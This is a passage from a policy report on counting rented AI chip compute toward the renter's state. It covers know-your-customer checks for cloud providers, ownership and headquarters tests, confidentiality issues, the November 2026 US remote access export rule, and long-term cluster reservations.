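The table below combines three lists. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts banks' know-your-customer rules to companies that rent out AI chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues) surveys what providers already record, and Avellar and Grunewald set out what chip exporters should collect about buyers.

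| Field | Who holds it today | How to check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity (name, registration or tax number, directors) | Provider; customer's bank | Company registers | Shell companies, forged papers |
| Place of residence | Provider; company register | Registered office, billing address, network addresses used to log in | Companies can register almost anywhere; software can mask a user's location |
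| Ownership chain to the ultimate parent | Customer; some registers; commercial databases | Share registers, corporate filings | Hidden owners, incomplete databases, changes after signing |
| End customer behind a reseller | Reseller | Reseller's contracts and invoices | Confidentiality clauses, further resale, providers that don't ask |
| Chip type, quantity and hours | Provider | Invoices compared with allocation logs | Provider and customer agree to under-record |
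| Broad category of use | Customer; provider can partly infer it | Customer's declaration compared with network and power data | Disguised workloads, front companies with a plausible business |

Legal identity should be the easiest thing to establish about a large customer. Egan and Heim point out that any company renting on this scale will already have given identity documents to its bank, and that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually involve a sales team. Small customers are harder to identify. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of what providers collect at sign-up, and that in 2024 websites were already claiming to produce convincing fake identity documents with AI.

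The ownership chain is more of a problem, partly because banking rules require slightly different information. Under the US definition that Egan and Heim adopt, a "beneficial owner" is an individual who owns or controls at least 25% of a company, or who exercises substantial control over it. A large listed company may have no 25% shareholder, so the check would produce the names of a few senior managers. A renter-based count needs the company at the top of the chain and the location of its headquarters. Avellar and Grunewald's list is closer to this, since it includes parent companies, the structure of subsidiaries and the percentage that each shareholder owns.

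The end customer behind a reseller gets the least attention. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate the details of sublessors "where relevant" when they ask about the purpose of a rental. Datasection evidently knows something about the final customer behind its Tokyo intermediary but won't name that customer. So the information may often exist, and the difficulty is getting resellers to pass it on. An agreement could require every resale contract to include a duty to identify the next customer, down to the company that runs the chips.

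Providers may also prefer not to ask. US guidance for exporters already forbids "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the goods. The November 2026 rule extends this pressure to data centres. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use if the data centre won't provide customer information.

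Providers would need to know the category of use if an agreement exempted medical research, say, or counted training separately, but not if it counted only total compute. Heim and colleagues think providers could recognise the largest training runs from data they already have. In 2024 such a run would have kept tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet.

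The experimental support for this is encouraging but narrow. Researchers trained classifiers on records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT, and the classifiers told ten model designs apart with 95% accuracy. A count would need a somewhat different distinction. Researchers in this field had also mostly studied jobs they ran themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and Heim and colleagues note that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means a false report to a regulator. A customer that wanted to disguise training could also change its traffic patterns, with some loss of efficiency.

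### From bank checks to cloud checks

The American government first asked for checks on cloud customers because of hacking, not AI. An executive order of January 2021 told the Commerce Department to require providers of rented computers and storage, known as "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), to verify and record who opened accounts with them.

Egan and Heim applied the idea of customer checks to AI in October 2023, after Microsoft's Brad Smith had called for something similar. Under their scheme, checks would begin once a customer's accumulated use approached a threshold, initially about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4. Providers would set warnings at, for instance, 50% and 80% of the threshold and cut off any customer that reached it without passing the checks. They would also report customers that matched a high-risk profile, such as one whose funding had no clear source.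 Egan and Heim saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can suspend access at any time, while a government cannot recall an exported chip.

They expected the burden to be light because most customers would use far less compute than the threshold and a handful far more. A threshold suits a search for dangerous models, but a national total also has to include the compute that smaller customers use. Providers could check large customers fully and assign the rest to states by billing address. If a provider's 40 largest customers accounted for 95% of its chip-hours (an invented figure), full checks on those 40 would leave only 5% of the hours assigned on the weak evidence of a billing address.

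The banking precedent also gives some reason for caution. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, but so did evasion, as customers split their cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice known as "structuring". By one estimate, complying with financial-crime rules also cost US institutions $40.7 billion in 2022.

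*Governing Through the Cloud*, published in March 2024, proposed a wider role for providers, who would help protect AI developers' models from theft, keep records, verify what customers told them and enforce rules by restricting access. Counting compute toward the renter's state depends mostly on the record-keeping, which Heim and colleagues consider highly feasible because providers already do much of it.

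By then the Commerce Department had published a proposal of its own, on 29 January 2024. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) traces it to the order of January 2021 and to part of the October 2023 order on AI. The law firm Blank Rome describes its three main elements:

- American IaaS providers and their foreign resellers would run a written programme for identifying customers.
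- The Commerce Department could restrict or forbid access by certain foreign people, or by people in certain countries.
- Providers and resellers would report foreign customers known to be training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the proposal also covered services that speed up websites or translate their names into network addresses. It called for internal and outside audits, government approval of each provider's programme, and civil and criminal penalties. Heim and colleagues report that critics argued identifying every foreign customer would do little against hackers and would harm privacy and the competitiveness of American providers.

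The comment period ended on 29 April 2024, and the department does not seem to have issued a final rule or a notice withdrawing the proposal since. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025, two months after the October 2023 order was revoked.

If the rule had taken effect, it would have given a renter-based count some useful data, because American providers and their resellers would have known who all their foreign customers were. But it would not have covered a British provider such as Nscale using its own chips in Norway. The duty to report AI training would also have missed a lot of compute. The 2023 order set its threshold for foreign customers' models at 10^26 operations. At 40% utilisation, the whole Norwegian cluster would need about two years to reach that.

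### Enhanced checks and audits

Avellar and Grunewald have since described a stricter check for companies that export chips, and most of the steps would carry over to companies that rent them out. In high-risk cases, the exporter would collect the buyer's ownership structure, the names of its leading executives and shareholders, the intended use and the location of the chips. It would then compare the names with government lists of restricted parties, probably using a commercial platform that searches corporate filings, and submit a signed form.

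A KYC compliance audit would test whether exporters had checked their customers. Accredited auditors would report on each customer in a standard machine-readable format, and software would compare the reports with licences and shipping records to find customers whose checks were missing. Officials would review the high-risk cases.

Avellar and Grunewald rate these methods alongside two others that bear on cloud customers:

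| Method | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced KYC checks | Medium | Not invasive |
| KYC compliance audits | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Low | Not invasive |
| Compute provisioning audits | Medium | Relatively invasive |

"Medium" means that a method gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated opponent could evade it. "Not invasive" means that it relies on public information or information the company already reports. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement and did not test the methods.

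The "not invasive" rating understates how invasive a renter-based count would be. The provider would have to link each customer's identity to the chip-hours they use and let an outsider see enough to verify the result. That is much closer to a provisioning audit, which is rated "relatively invasive".

Timing is another difference. Avellar and Grunewald describe enhanced checks as a way to screen customers before a sale and say they cannot be used for continuous monitoring. A customer could change owners during a five-year lease, so a provider would have to repeat the checks, perhaps every year and whenever the customer reported a change of ownership.

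Audits are also more important where provider and customer have close ties. Google uses its own chips, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in developers that rent from them. Heim and colleagues think such pairs have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest requiring more outside scrutiny and rewarding or protecting whistleblowers.

### Assigning a renter to a state

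Even a provider that has collected every field correctly needs a rule for assigning the customer to one state, and different rules can lead to different states. Tarn AI, an invented company, has its registered office in Singapore and its headquarters in London. A Chinese holding company owns 45% of it, an American fund 30% and a founder in Britain 25%. A private agreement lets the Chinese shareholder appoint four of the seven directors. Tarn rents 10 million chip-hours a year.

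| Test | Tarn's chip-hours count toward | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Residence (registered office) | Singapore | Company register |
| Headquarters | Britain | Company's own statements, location of its management |
| More than 50% ownership | No state, unless the rule has a fallback | Share register |
| Control | China | Private shareholder agreement |

The tests that come closest to showing who decides how Tarn uses the chips are also the hardest to apply. Anybody can look up a registered office in a public register, but Tarn can easily move it. Moving the headquarters is harder, though a company with managers in several countries can often choose which office to call its headquarters. Who controls Tarn can depend on a document that the provider will never see.

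A majority-ownership test misses stakes just below 50%. If the Chinese holding company raised its stake from 45% to 51% by buying shares from the American fund, all 10 million chip-hours would count toward China from the day of the sale. If it instead sold 15% to a second Chinese company, Chinese investors would still own 45% in total, but the largest single stake would drop to 30%. A rule would have to specify whether to add up stakes from the same state, and how to count the compute when nobody has a majority.

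Lowering the threshold to 25%, as in the beneficial-owner definition, creates the opposite problem. Tarn could then have up to three qualifying owners, each in a different state. Splitting the hours in proportion to the shares would count each hour once, giving China 4.5 million, the United States 3 million and Britain 2.5 million. But it would count hours against the American budget because of a fund that may have no say over Tarn's computing and whose investors may live elsewhere.

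American law has precedents for several of these tests. For exports of advanced chips, the United States considers where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this requirement dates from November 2023 and applies wherever the buyer is physically located. By contrast, ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that companies exporting Nvidia's H200 chips to China must list the intended remote users "located in" China and certain other states. On a literal reading of that phrase, ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary would not be on the list.

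In 2025 the United States also extended export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies. Partly in response to this and partly because of American tariffs, China imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, uses the episode to show that restrictions on cloud access might invite retaliation. The episode also suggests that governments would bargain hard over how an agreement defines ownership, though China was objecting to a restriction and not to a method of counting.

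A fixed order of tests would assign each customer to exactly one state. The rule could first look for a majority owner and use that owner's state. If there is no majority owner, it could use the state of whoever demonstrably controls the customer, and otherwise the state where the customer has its headquarters. The provider would repeat the tests for each owner up the chain until it reached the ultimate parent. Tarn would count toward China if somebody could prove the shareholder agreement, and otherwise toward Britain.

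Providers should probably not decide such cases themselves, because two of them might reach different answers about the same company. The parties could keep a shared register of large renters and their assigned states, which providers would consult as exporters now consult lists of restricted companies. A dispute about Tarn would then go to the parties once, instead of recurring at every provider.

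### Customers with several providers

Avellar and Grunewald argue that provisioning audits would probably need providers to share information. To enforce a cap on each customer, somebody has to add up that customer's use, and a customer trying to evade the cap could spread its work over several providers. They compare this sharing to arrangements in which banks exchange warning signs of fraud.

A state total is less demanding. If Tarn uses 4 million chip-hours at one provider and 6 million at another, and both assign Tarn's use to China, China's total rises by 10 million without the two providers exchanging anything. Providers still need to compare records in some cases, most obviously where the rule requires checks only on customers above a certain size. Suppose the threshold is a million chip-hours a year, or about 114 H100s running all year. The customer with 758 H100s in the earlier example,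 which uses 6.6 million chip-hours a year, could split its rental equally among seven providers and stay just below the threshold at each. Burst limits also require shared records.

Heim and colleagues think it would be hard to split the largest workloads among providers. If regulators set the threshold slightly above the compute used for current models, and the next generation needs about ten times as much, a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough capacity. The argument is reasonable for a single training run, which needs fast links between its chips. It is weaker for a use budget, which also counts small experiments and serving users, because a company can spread that work over many providers with little loss.

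Competitors that exchange customer lists may break American antitrust law. Egan and Heim recommend that the government publish guidance, and note that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have accepted the sharing of information about cybersecurity threats. They also suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names on both of their lists without revealing the rest.

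Comparing customer lists identifies a shared customer only if both providers list it under the same name. A group that rents through a Singapore subsidiary at one provider and an Irish one at another would produce no match, so the providers would have to compare the ultimate parent's registration number. Comparing the lists also doesn't add up the hours each customer rented. The providers could send those hours to an auditor, who would need to see only the customers that appeared on more than one list.

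### Confidentiality and conflicting laws

Providers regard much of this information as secret, as Zakaria found when he asked the big American cloud companies about their Chinese customers. Usage data can be sensitive for customers too, since a jump in a developer's use could reveal to its rivals that it had started training a large model. Tan reports that providers generally say they don't monitor customers' workloads, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical means to do so.

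A renter-based count doesn't require the provider to see a customer's code or data, or to report most personal details. Egan and Heim's list includes the birth dates, home addresses and identity numbers of key staff and owners, which help to verify a company but aren't needed in a report about national totals.

The harder problem is that several states may have power over the same records, and their laws can conflict. A provider may have its headquarters in one state, its data centre in another and its customer in a third. Heim and colleagues give the example of the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which Congress passed after American investigators had trouble getting data that American providers stored abroad. The EU's top court has struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data from the EU to the United States. A rule requiring providers in Europe to send the names of their customers'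 owners to the US government could meet the same objection.

Distrust between governments adds to the legal difficulty. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies to help with the state's intelligence work when told to. American law allows the government to collect information about foreigners from American cloud companies, and Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries. If a counting rule exposed Chinese companies' records to American officials, the companies would have another reason to look for providers outside the agreement.

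Heim and colleagues suggest that, among close allies, a provider could report to the government of the country where its customer is domiciled, as long as the two governments exchange some information. This suits a renter-based count, because the record goes to the state that has to declare the compute. But that state would hold the only copy, and if it is near its cap, it has the strongest reason to suppress the record. Sending a second copy to the host state would reduce this risk. If the customer is a subsidiary, its state of domicile would also have to forward the record to the ultimate parent's state.

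### Reporting only totals by state

In the most private design, each provider would report one table without customer names, with a row for each renting state and columns for chip types and chip-hours. Heim and colleagues favour aggregated, anonymous statistics for a related purpose, to let regulators follow trends in AI development without learning companies' secrets.

Reporting only totals by country may do little to protect customers' confidentiality. Spring accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, so a row for China in Nscale's table would nearly reveal ByteDance's use. A national authority could merge the tables of all providers in the country before passing them on, but that would hide little in a country with one or two large foreign customers.

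The table also leaves outsiders unable to check several things:

- They could not tell whether a provider had put Tarn's 10 million chip-hours under Britain or China, because the grand total is the same.
- If a reseller and the original provider both reported the same chips, the duplicate would look like two customers.
- If one company rented from three providers, nobody could work out its combined peak for a burst limit.
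- If the renting state declared less than the providers reported, nobody could trace the difference to a contract.

An auditor could look at the customers' names and give the other parties only the totals and an opinion on them. How well this works depends on which customers the auditor checks. Suppose a provider has 200 customers and has assigned one of them to the wrong state. An auditor who checks 50 at random has a 25% chance of finding the error, even if that customer uses 40% of the provider's chip-hours. Starting with the largest customers would reveal an error of that size almost at once. This method would miss most errors among small customers, but those would matter less unless many of the customers were parts of the same group.

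Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could get high-level data on compute use on request, while providers keep the details confidential unless an investigation needs them. In an international version, all parties would see the totals, and an inspector could ask to see a particular customer's file. The host state or the provider could refuse, so the agreement would have to specify what follows a refusal. One option is to count the disputed hours toward the state that the challenger names until someone produces the evidence, although rivals could abuse this by challenging every large contract.

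A provider could also change the file before anyone opened it. To make such changes detectable, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its full customer table on the day it reports its totals. Any later change to the table would produce a different fingerprint, and the fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the table if the provider mixes in some random data. The published proposals don't include this step. It would show only that the table hadn't changed since that day, and the table could have been false from the start.

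## The US remote access rule of November 2026

An American export rule now requires chip suppliers and foreign data centres to find out which large customers are Chinese. It identifies these customers by the location of their headquarters and that of their ultimate parent, wherever the chips are. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which means it applies while the agency collects comments, until 19 January 2027. According to BIS's press release (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid restrictions on chip shipments.

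The remote access rule seems to come closer to renter-based counting than any other law in force. But BIS designed it to restrict access, and many of its details would not suit a count.

### What needs a licence

The rule works mainly through chip shipments. A supplier needs a licence to export covered chips or servers, send them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a country, if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. National Law Review calculates that this equals 758 H100s, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks. In American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable.

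The rule covers rentals by companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of more than 20 states under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran (the "listed states"). The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States. National Law Review points out that a Chinese company can still rent chips in an American data centre without triggering the rule, because those chips have not left the country.

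BIS decides applications under the rule case by case. For direct sales to the listed states, according to Katten, it mostly applies a presumption of denial. On paper, a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of renting a large number of advanced chips in Norway than of buying them.

The rule refers only to the headquarters of the company and of its ultimate parent, so an American bank's branch in Shanghai would probably fall outside it. Some summaries describe the covered customers more broadly. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes companies located in a listed state and companies owned or controlled by people there.

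The difference also matters for Tarn AI, the invented company with its headquarters in London and a 45% Chinese shareholder that appoints most of the directors. Jones Day's description covers Tarn, but under the rule itself, coverage depends on whether the Chinese shareholder counts as its "ultimate parent". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) concludes from the rule's due-diligence note that BIS seems to consider control as well as ownership, which would make Tarn Chinese under the rule.

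The rule also covers computing done for a company in a listed state. According to Holland & Knight, BIS explains that this includes a customer from an unlisted state that trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them, or supplies it with models. A provider therefore needs some idea of whom its customer works for, as well as who owns it.

### Linked data centres and changes of use

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of linked ones. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), linked data centres are facilities whose network lets them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. If a provider rents a Chinese company 300 H100s at each of three linked sites, the company has access to 900 chips, or about 14 million TPP, and the rule applies. If the sites are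 not linked, each provides less than 5 million TPP and none reaches the threshold.

Read literally, the definition could cover much of a large public cloud, including sites in different countries, because cloud companies routinely copy data and move work between sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider keeping machines that serve customers from listed states separate from their other machines. This might keep some groups of machines below the threshold without reducing the total compute that Chinese companies rent.

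A provider may also need a licence when no chips move. If a data centre in Sydney buys 1,000 H100s for Australian customers and later rents 800 of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Australia. The licence requirement applies to whoever has the chips, even if they took no part in importing them. In the host-renter matrix, this would move 800 chips from Australia's column to China's. A host-based record would not change, which is why export controls that covered only shipments missed it.

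### Services that were already running

Data centres that were already providing this much compute to companies from listed states when BIS published the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gives the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that the provider must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it.

Nscale's cluster in Norway would probably fall under this provision. Its 2,000 B200s, at 36,000 TPP each, total 72 million TPP, six times the threshold, and the customer's ultimate parent is ByteDance.

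The provision refers to a "significant volume of compute power" without defining it. WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million TPP threshold. It is also unclear what rule a provider would break by continuing without a licence, because the chips may have arrived lawfully, nobody is shipping them again, and their use hasn't changed. The stated penalty is "future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS's main threat is to cut the provider off from new American chips.

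### The exemption for recommender systems

No licence is needed if the customer uses the compute only for a "commercial recommender system", software that chooses which products or videos to show each user. Holland & Knight quotes the definition, which requires the system to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things. A system that generates text, images or other new content does not qualify. A social media company that rents a cluster to rank videos loses the exemption if it also uses the cluster to train a chatbot.

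Katten points out an inconsistency in the rule. According to one statement in its explanatory text, providers serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence, which would leave the exemption with little purpose. But BIS's summary, its account of the 90-day provision, and the regulation itself all exempt these systems. The exemption therefore seems to apply, though Katten advises providers to confirm this before relying on it.

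This exemption makes sense for a rule about dangerous AI models, but a national total would need to include the exempt compute. A company like ByteDance may use a lot of chips for recommendations and could switch them to training a language model. The supplier still has to report the customer, the TPP provided and the checks it made, but the report can't easily show whether the customer used the chips only for recommendations.

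### What suppliers must find out

To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, the supplier must obtain information about how the data centre screens its own customers, including whether anyone in a listed state directly or indirectly owns or controls them. National Law Review reports that BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If the data centre won't answer, the supplier can still avoid being presumed to have known by resolving the doubt before shipping.

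This disclosure requirement goes further than the headquarters test. A Chinese fund's 10% stake in a London company does not make the company Chinese under the rule, but a data centre might have to disclose the stake so that the supplier could rule out control. Providers could follow the same procedure for a renter-based count, collecting broad ownership information and then applying a narrower test to assign each customer to a state.

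The rule also covers providers such as Nscale, which the 2024 proposal on cloud customers would not have covered. Nscale's chip suppliers must ask about its customers before selling it more chips, and Nscale itself needs a licence if it starts using its existing chips in a restricted way.

The information stays mostly with companies. Suppliers keep the records in case BIS asks for them, and they have to warn buyers that a later change of use may need a licence. Katten advises providers to write contracts that forbid restricted use and resale, allow audits and let the provider suspend service. It also suggests tracking the TPP allocated to each customer group across linked sites. A provider that follows this advice will have most of what a renter-based count needs, but not the hours.

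### Capacity instead of hours

The 12 million TPP threshold is a limit on computing speed and says nothing about how long the customer has the chips. A short rental of many chips can therefore trigger the rule when a much larger amount of compute, spread over time or over several sites, does not. The cases below are invented:

| Rental by a Chinese company | TPP at each data centre | Chip-hours in a year | Above the threshold? |
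|---|---|---|---|
| 800 H100s for one day | 12.7 million | 19,200 | Yes |
| 700 H100s at one data centre, all year | 11.1 million | 6.1 million | No |
| 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked data centres, all year | 11.1 million | 61 million | No |

The company in the last row uses over 3,000 times as many chip-hours as the one in the first. The threshold resembles a burst limit, but applies separately to each data centre or linked group.

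If licence applications state the TPP that each data centre provides, BIS could still add up the licences it grants to estimate roughly how much capacity companies from listed states may rent. The total would leave out rentals below the threshold, recommender systems, data centres in the United States and chips that American rules do not cover. It would also measure capacity rather than the amount of compute used over time.

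### Adding customers together

Suppose four unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s at the same data centre. Each has access to 4.7 million TPP, and together they have 19 million. Whether the provider needs a licence depends on whether it has to add the four amounts together.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers it unresolved whether the threshold applies to each company separately or to several companies combined. Katten describes it as applying to "a" company and recommends tracking it by customer group. BIS's summary refers to data centres that supply significant volumes of compute to "companies" headquartered in listed states, while a later passage refers to access for "an entity".

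Adding the customers together is the better reading, though BIS has not said so explicitly. The wording that National Law Review quotes from the regulation sets the threshold by what the data centre "is providing or will provide", and it describes the recipients in the plural. Separate thresholds would also undermine the rule's purpose, because a provider could rent 700 H100s to each of 100 Chinese companies, 70,000 chips in all, without a licence. The singular "an entity" is weak evidence for separate thresholds, because lawyers often use the singular to mean "one or more". A cautious provider would add the customers together anyway, at least until BIS answers the comments.

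The sum would also combine customers from different countries. A Chinese company with 500 H100s and a Russian one with 300 would exceed the threshold together, so the provider would need a licence. To check the rule, a provider can therefore keep one running total for all listed states. For a renter-based count, it would have to split this total by state and also count the compute of customers from every other state separately.

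### Three bases in one rule

Under the rule's second licence requirement, suppliers need a licence to send covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will rent them. BIS considers these countries to have a high risk of diversion to forbidden buyers. Its summary lists only these five, though the Commerce Department can add others. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates as a new destination.

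An exception applies if the company receiving or using the chips, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States, but the supplier must then report each transaction monthly. The exception covers only the requirement for the five countries. WilmerHale notes that American companies' data centres are not exempt from the restriction on serving customers from listed states.

| Where the chips go | Provider | Main customer | Licence needed? | Basis |
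|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | British | Norwegian company | No | – |
| Norway | British | Chinese company, over 12 million TPP | Yes | Renter's headquarters or parent |
| Malaysia | Malaysian | Malaysian company | Yes | Destination |
| Malaysia | American | Malaysian company | No, but monthly reports | Provider's headquarters or parent |
| Malaysia | American | Chinese company, over 12 million TPP | Yes | Renter's headquarters or parent |
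| Malaysia | Malaysian | Chinese company, over 12 million TPP | Yes, on two grounds | Destination and renter |

Oracle's reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent is like the fifth case. Oracle could import chips into Malaysia for its other customers without a licence, but would need one for chips meant for Tencent.

The destination matters because a smuggler can physically remove chips from a warehouse in Malaysia. The provider's nationality matters because BIS seems to trust American companies more to keep their chips where they say they are. The renter's nationality matters because a Chinese company can rent chips over the network. An export rule can combine these three criteria, but a national count that added them up would count some chips twice.

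According to National Law Review, the monthly reports include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the type and number of chips, and their TPP. These reports would help to build a register of chips by host state for five countries, but only for chips going to American companies. The licences for serving customers from listed states would help to build one by renter. Neither the reports nor the licences cover an ordinary rental, such as a French company renting from a Norwegian provider.

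BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status for those countries in the American export control system. A renter-based agreement would also need host states to cooperate, but its members would have accepted the rules themselves.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

American law gives BIS power over exports, but the agency had long held that renting out computing capacity was not an export. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS first took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014. It took a similar view of software, so a company could let foreigners use a program on an American server if they couldn't download it.

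The new rule avoids a direct contradiction by regulating the hardware. A supplier needs a licence because it ships chips knowing how the recipient will use them. BIS had already attached a similar condition to chip sales in a rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026), which required Chinese buyers of certain chips to screen their own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

BIS's legal argument is weaker when the chips stay where they are. BIS then has to call a change of customer a "transfer", and for services that were already running, even the customer hasn't changed. WilmerHale doubts whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes every part of the rule.

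BIS also claims that its 2023 control on chip exports, which uses the same headquarters and parent tests, already covered some rentals. That control refers to chips "for an entity" that meets either test. In its explanation of the new rule, which Holland & Knight quotes, BIS interprets this wording as covering a data centre if such an entity is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50% of the total compute. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

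The two tests cover different rentals. If a Chinese company rents 600 H100s in a data centre with 1,000, it has more than half the compute but less than 12 million TPP, so only the older control applies. If it rents 40,000 in a data centre with 100,000, only the new control applies. The 50% test has a drawback for counting, because the treatment of a rental depends on how much compute the data centre has in total. The same 600 chips would fall outside the older control if the provider installed another 500 for other customers.

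Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable", and there is evidence on both sides. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said that the licence requirement for chips "for" companies headquartered in listed states predated the AI Diffusion Rule and was still in force. But it also told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using their chips if they otherwise complied with the export rules. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) described the requirement as covering chips "destined for" such companies, which sounds more like delivery than rental. If specialists in export law read the control this way, data-centre operators probably did too. BIS also describes its new restriction as a "logical extension" of existing controls, which implies that those controls did not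 go as far.

Congress could settle the question of authority by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS restrict foreign adversaries' access to technologies such as AI chips through cloud services. The House passed the bill 369 to 22, but it had not become law by 18 November 2026, according to WilmerHale. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. BIS had lobbied for the bill, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the agency thought it needed new powers. The lobbying is some evidence of that, but an agency may also want Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has.

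Nvidia has reportedly set its own limit, aimed at customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. BIS's reading of the 2023 control uses the same share, but Nvidia's limit seems to apply to all the chips a customer owns rather than to those in one data centre. A provider with 10,000 chips could then rent 5,000 to Chinese firms, and one with 100,000 could rent them 50,000. The limit would therefore stop providers from serving mainly Chinese customers, but it would not cap the total compute that Chinese companies rent.

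## Long-term reservations of whole clusters

Many leases go well beyond BIS's 50% test and give one customer every chip in a cluster for years. If a count includes only the computation such a customer runs, the renting state's total leaves out the customer's idle chips. An agreement could instead treat the customer as the owner of the chips. Accountants, statisticians and tax lawyers all have tests for when a long rental amounts to ownership, though they wrote them for other purposes.

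### What a reservation commits the customer to

With hourly rental, the provider bears the risk that nobody will want its chips. A customer with a reservation pays for the whole term whether or not it uses the chips, and nobody else may use them during that time. This difference affects the definition of cloud computing in *Measurement of Cloud Computing in National Accounts* (2023), by the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, through which the UN, the IMF and other bodies maintain the rules for measuring economies. The paper limits the term to services supplied on demand, which excludes access that a customer orders in advance for a fixed period, such as a year.

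Much of the new capacity in South-east Asia will serve Chinese customers under contracts of five to seven years, according to Tan. If chip performance keeps doubling every 1.9 years, new chips will be about six times as fast as the rented ones when a five-year contract ends, and 13 times as fast after seven years. The provider then gets back machines that have lost most of their value.

Some providers buy the chips only once they have a customer. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the server maker Aivres found a customer for the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat before selling Indosat any machines. The customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. After INF Tech signed, Indosat bought 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 2,304 in all, for about $100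 million. The racks were in Jakarta by October 2025.

Companies may also reserve chips because they fear losing access later. On 12 November 2026, a week before the US remote access rule took effect, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported that Chinese companies were approaching data-centre operators abroad. They expected an espionage scandal to push Washington towards tighter controls. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in capacity, and smaller laboratories were considering doing so. The report relies on three unnamed sources and gives no quantities. Companies that reserve chips for this reason may have no immediate work for them.

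### What changes in the count

Tencent's reported deal with the Japanese provider Datasection shows how much it matters how a reservation is counted. Suppose Tencent has all 15,000 of the chips, or 37,500 H100e at Zakaria's conversion rate, and runs them at 30% of peak, a figure invented for this example.

| What the count records | Amount credited to China | Are idle chips included? |
|---|---|---|
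| Operations executed | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP a year, or 99 million chip-hours at full speed | No |
| Hours reserved | 329 million chip-hours a year | Yes |
| Chips treated as owned | A stock of 37,500 H100e | Yes |

Counting reserved hours instead of operations changes China's flow by a factor of more than three. Treating the chips as owned also adds them to China's stock, and the host states must then subtract them from theirs.

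The idle 70% could count toward the host, the renter or nobody, but the renter has the best claim because only it can use the chips. The provider has promised not to sell them to anyone else, so the host state's own companies cannot use them. But hours when the provider failed to deliver should not count toward the renter. Datasection flagged delays at its Sydney data centre in April 2026 because materials and equipment arrived late, w.media reports. Counting from the day the parties signed would have credited the renting state with chips that were not yet running.

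### Lease accounting under IFRS 16

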